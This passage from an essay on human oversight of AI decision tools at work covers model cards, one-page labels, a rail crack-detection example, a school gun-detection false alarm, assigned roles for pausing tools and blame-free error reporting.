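None of these rules requires an employer to show workers what share of the tool's flags are correct at their own site, or to check that they have understood it. It is reasonable to argue for leaving this to employers, since a regulator could hardly write one notice to suit radiographers, pilots and call screeners. But the law could require employers to make sure workers understand the tool's errors without prescribing the wording. An inspectorate could ask five randomly chosen workers how often the tool misses a fault and where, and compare their answers with the employer's figures.

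### Model cards and one-page labels

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document in which the developer states what a model is for, how it performs and what data was used to test it. They recommended reporting results separately for different groups and conditions, which would reveal a weakness such as poor performance in tunnels. Model cards are useful to buyers and regulators, but are often too technical for a worker in the middle of a shift.

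In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed a one-page version for clinicians, the "Model Facts" label. Their example, for a sepsis model, included a summary, performance figures, directions for use and warnings about when not to use the model. They did not test whether the label improves clinicians' decisions.

A supplier cannot complete such a label alone, because some of the facts come from the site:

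| Entry on the label | Crack-finding tool | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Picks out track images that may show a crack | Supplier |
| Do not use it to | Declare a rail safe | Supplier |
| Supplier's test | Share of cracks found, share of sound rails flagged, number of each tested | Supplier |
| Result on this line | 90 of 100 cracks found, 495 false alarms | Railway |
| Known weak spot | Found only 12 of 20 cracks in tunnels | Railway |
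| Not tested in | Snow | Railway |
| Valid for | This camera, software version and threshold only | Both |
| To report an error or ask for a pause | Duty controller's telephone number | Railway |

The label is a reference sheet and does not replace the notice or the practice images. Its "valid for" entry is easy to overlook, but it gives the software version the figures apply to. If the screen shows a different version, the inspector can see at once that the figures are out of date.

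### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

Accurate information can also fail to reach the person who acts on an alert. On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been eating crisps outside after football practice. The system had apparently mistaken his empty crisp packet for a gun.

According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's security staff reviewed the alert, found no weapon and cancelled it. The principal did not realise the alert had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local police. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched the student, and found no weapon.

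Omnilert, which supplies the system, said the process worked as intended because it quickly put the image in front of people. The first review did catch the software's mistake. But the correction did not stop the response, because the principal could still act on the alert without knowing that someone had cancelled it.

Adding a second reviewer might not have helped. That depends on whether either reviewer can call the police alone or both have to agree. Suppose each reviewer accepts 10% of false alarms and dismisses 5% of real guns, and their mistakes are independent.

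| Who can trigger a police response | False alarms that bring the police | Real guns that both together fail to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer alone | 19% | 0.25% |
| Only both together | 1% | about 10% |

A school might reasonably let either reviewer call the police, because a missed gun could lead to many deaths. It would then have to accept more false alarms and make the response to each one less dangerous. It could also require whoever calls the police to check the alert's current status first, and it could send every cancellation to everyone who received the alert. These steps would have addressed the failure at Kenwood without making it harder to respond to a real gun.

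### Written roles and the authority to stop the tool

*An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine* (Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues) recommends defining everyone's responsibilities in advance to prevent diffusion of responsibility. It also notes that a doctor who takes due care when relying on a tool is not responsible for the data that went into it. Written roles should therefore cover the supplier and managers as well as the worker.

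For each tool, an employer has to name who checks its outputs, who may override them, who can stop the tool and who receives reports of errors. Overriding affects one image, while stopping the tool affects all of them, so different people may need to make these decisions. An inspector who sees one odd flag can dismiss it. If the tool usually flags 585 images in 10,000 and one morning flags only 300, the cause could be a dirty lens or a changed threshold, and the tool may be missing cracks all along the line.

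The authority to stop a tool is of little use if the railway cannot manage without it. At 40 seconds an image, inspectors need 6.5 hours, or about one shift, to check the 585 flagged images. Without the tool, checking all 10,000 would take 111 hours, or about 16 shifts. A controller who knows that only two inspectors are on duty will be very reluctant to stop the tool. The railway therefore needs a practical fallback, such as checking tunnel images first and running trains more slowly over the rest of the track until inspectors catch up.

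The employer should also decide beforehand what justifies pausing the tool, because a controller who has to prove that it is faulty will usually wait too long. For example, the employer could require a pause whenever the number of flags halves or doubles without an obvious reason. Some pauses will turn out to be unnecessary, but if managers criticise the controller for the first one, the next controller will probably hesitate.

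### Reporting errors without automatic blame

An inspector who reports a crack that the tool missed may also reveal that a colleague opened the same image and saw nothing. The inspector might keep quiet to preserve the relationship, and the railway would then lose one of its few chances to learn about a miss.

In aviation, EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers to report serious safety events within 72 hours. Employers may not penalise staff for what a report contains, except in cases such as wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. In the United States, pilots can report to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental breach if the pilot reports it within ten days. British rail workers can report safety concerns confidentially to an independent service,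 CIRAS.

The railway can protect staff from blame and still investigate why two people and a tool all missed the crack, and retrain anyone who needs it. It should also tell the person who reported the error what it found, since people tend to stop reporting if they never hear back.

The investigation needs the original image, the tool's score and the software version. The AI Act requires employers who control a high-risk system's automatic records to keep them for at least six months. That may be too short for a railway, because a crew might find a crack a year after the tool first missed it. The railway could keep all images of a section of track until its next full inspection, and keep images of tunnels for longer.

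### Who does what for the crack-finding tool

| Duty | Who is responsible | When |
|---|---|---|
| Provide test results, known weaknesses and a list of changes | Supplier | Before purchase and before every update |
| Measure errors on the line and update the label | Track data team | Before first use and after every change |
| Approve the threshold and the number of misses it implies | Head of track safety | Whenever the label changes |
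| Train inspectors and check that they know the figures | Depot manager | Before their first shift with each version |
| Roster enough time for the required checks | Depot manager | Every shift |
| Check all flagged images and all tunnel images, and override the tool where necessary | Inspector | Every shift |
| Settle cases where the inspector's two answers differ | Second inspector | The same shift |
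| Send a crew, or cancel the visit and tell everyone involved | Duty controller | As soon as a decision changes |
| Pause the tool and start the fallback | Duty controller, at any inspector's request | At once |
| Allow the tool to restart | Head of track safety | After the data team finds the cause |
| Report a missed crack or a strange output | Anyone who notices it | The same day |
| Investigate the report and reply | Track data team, with an investigator from outside the depot if someone could have been hurt | Within two weeks |

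Each duty is assigned to a named role, so the railway also needs a deputy for nights and holidays. A small railway may have to give several duties to one person. However, the depot manager should not be able to restart the tool, because a manager who is short of inspectors has a strong reason to restart it too early.

The railway can test these arrangements by issuing a practice alert, cancelling it ten minutes later and then asking everyone who received the alert whether it is still in effect.
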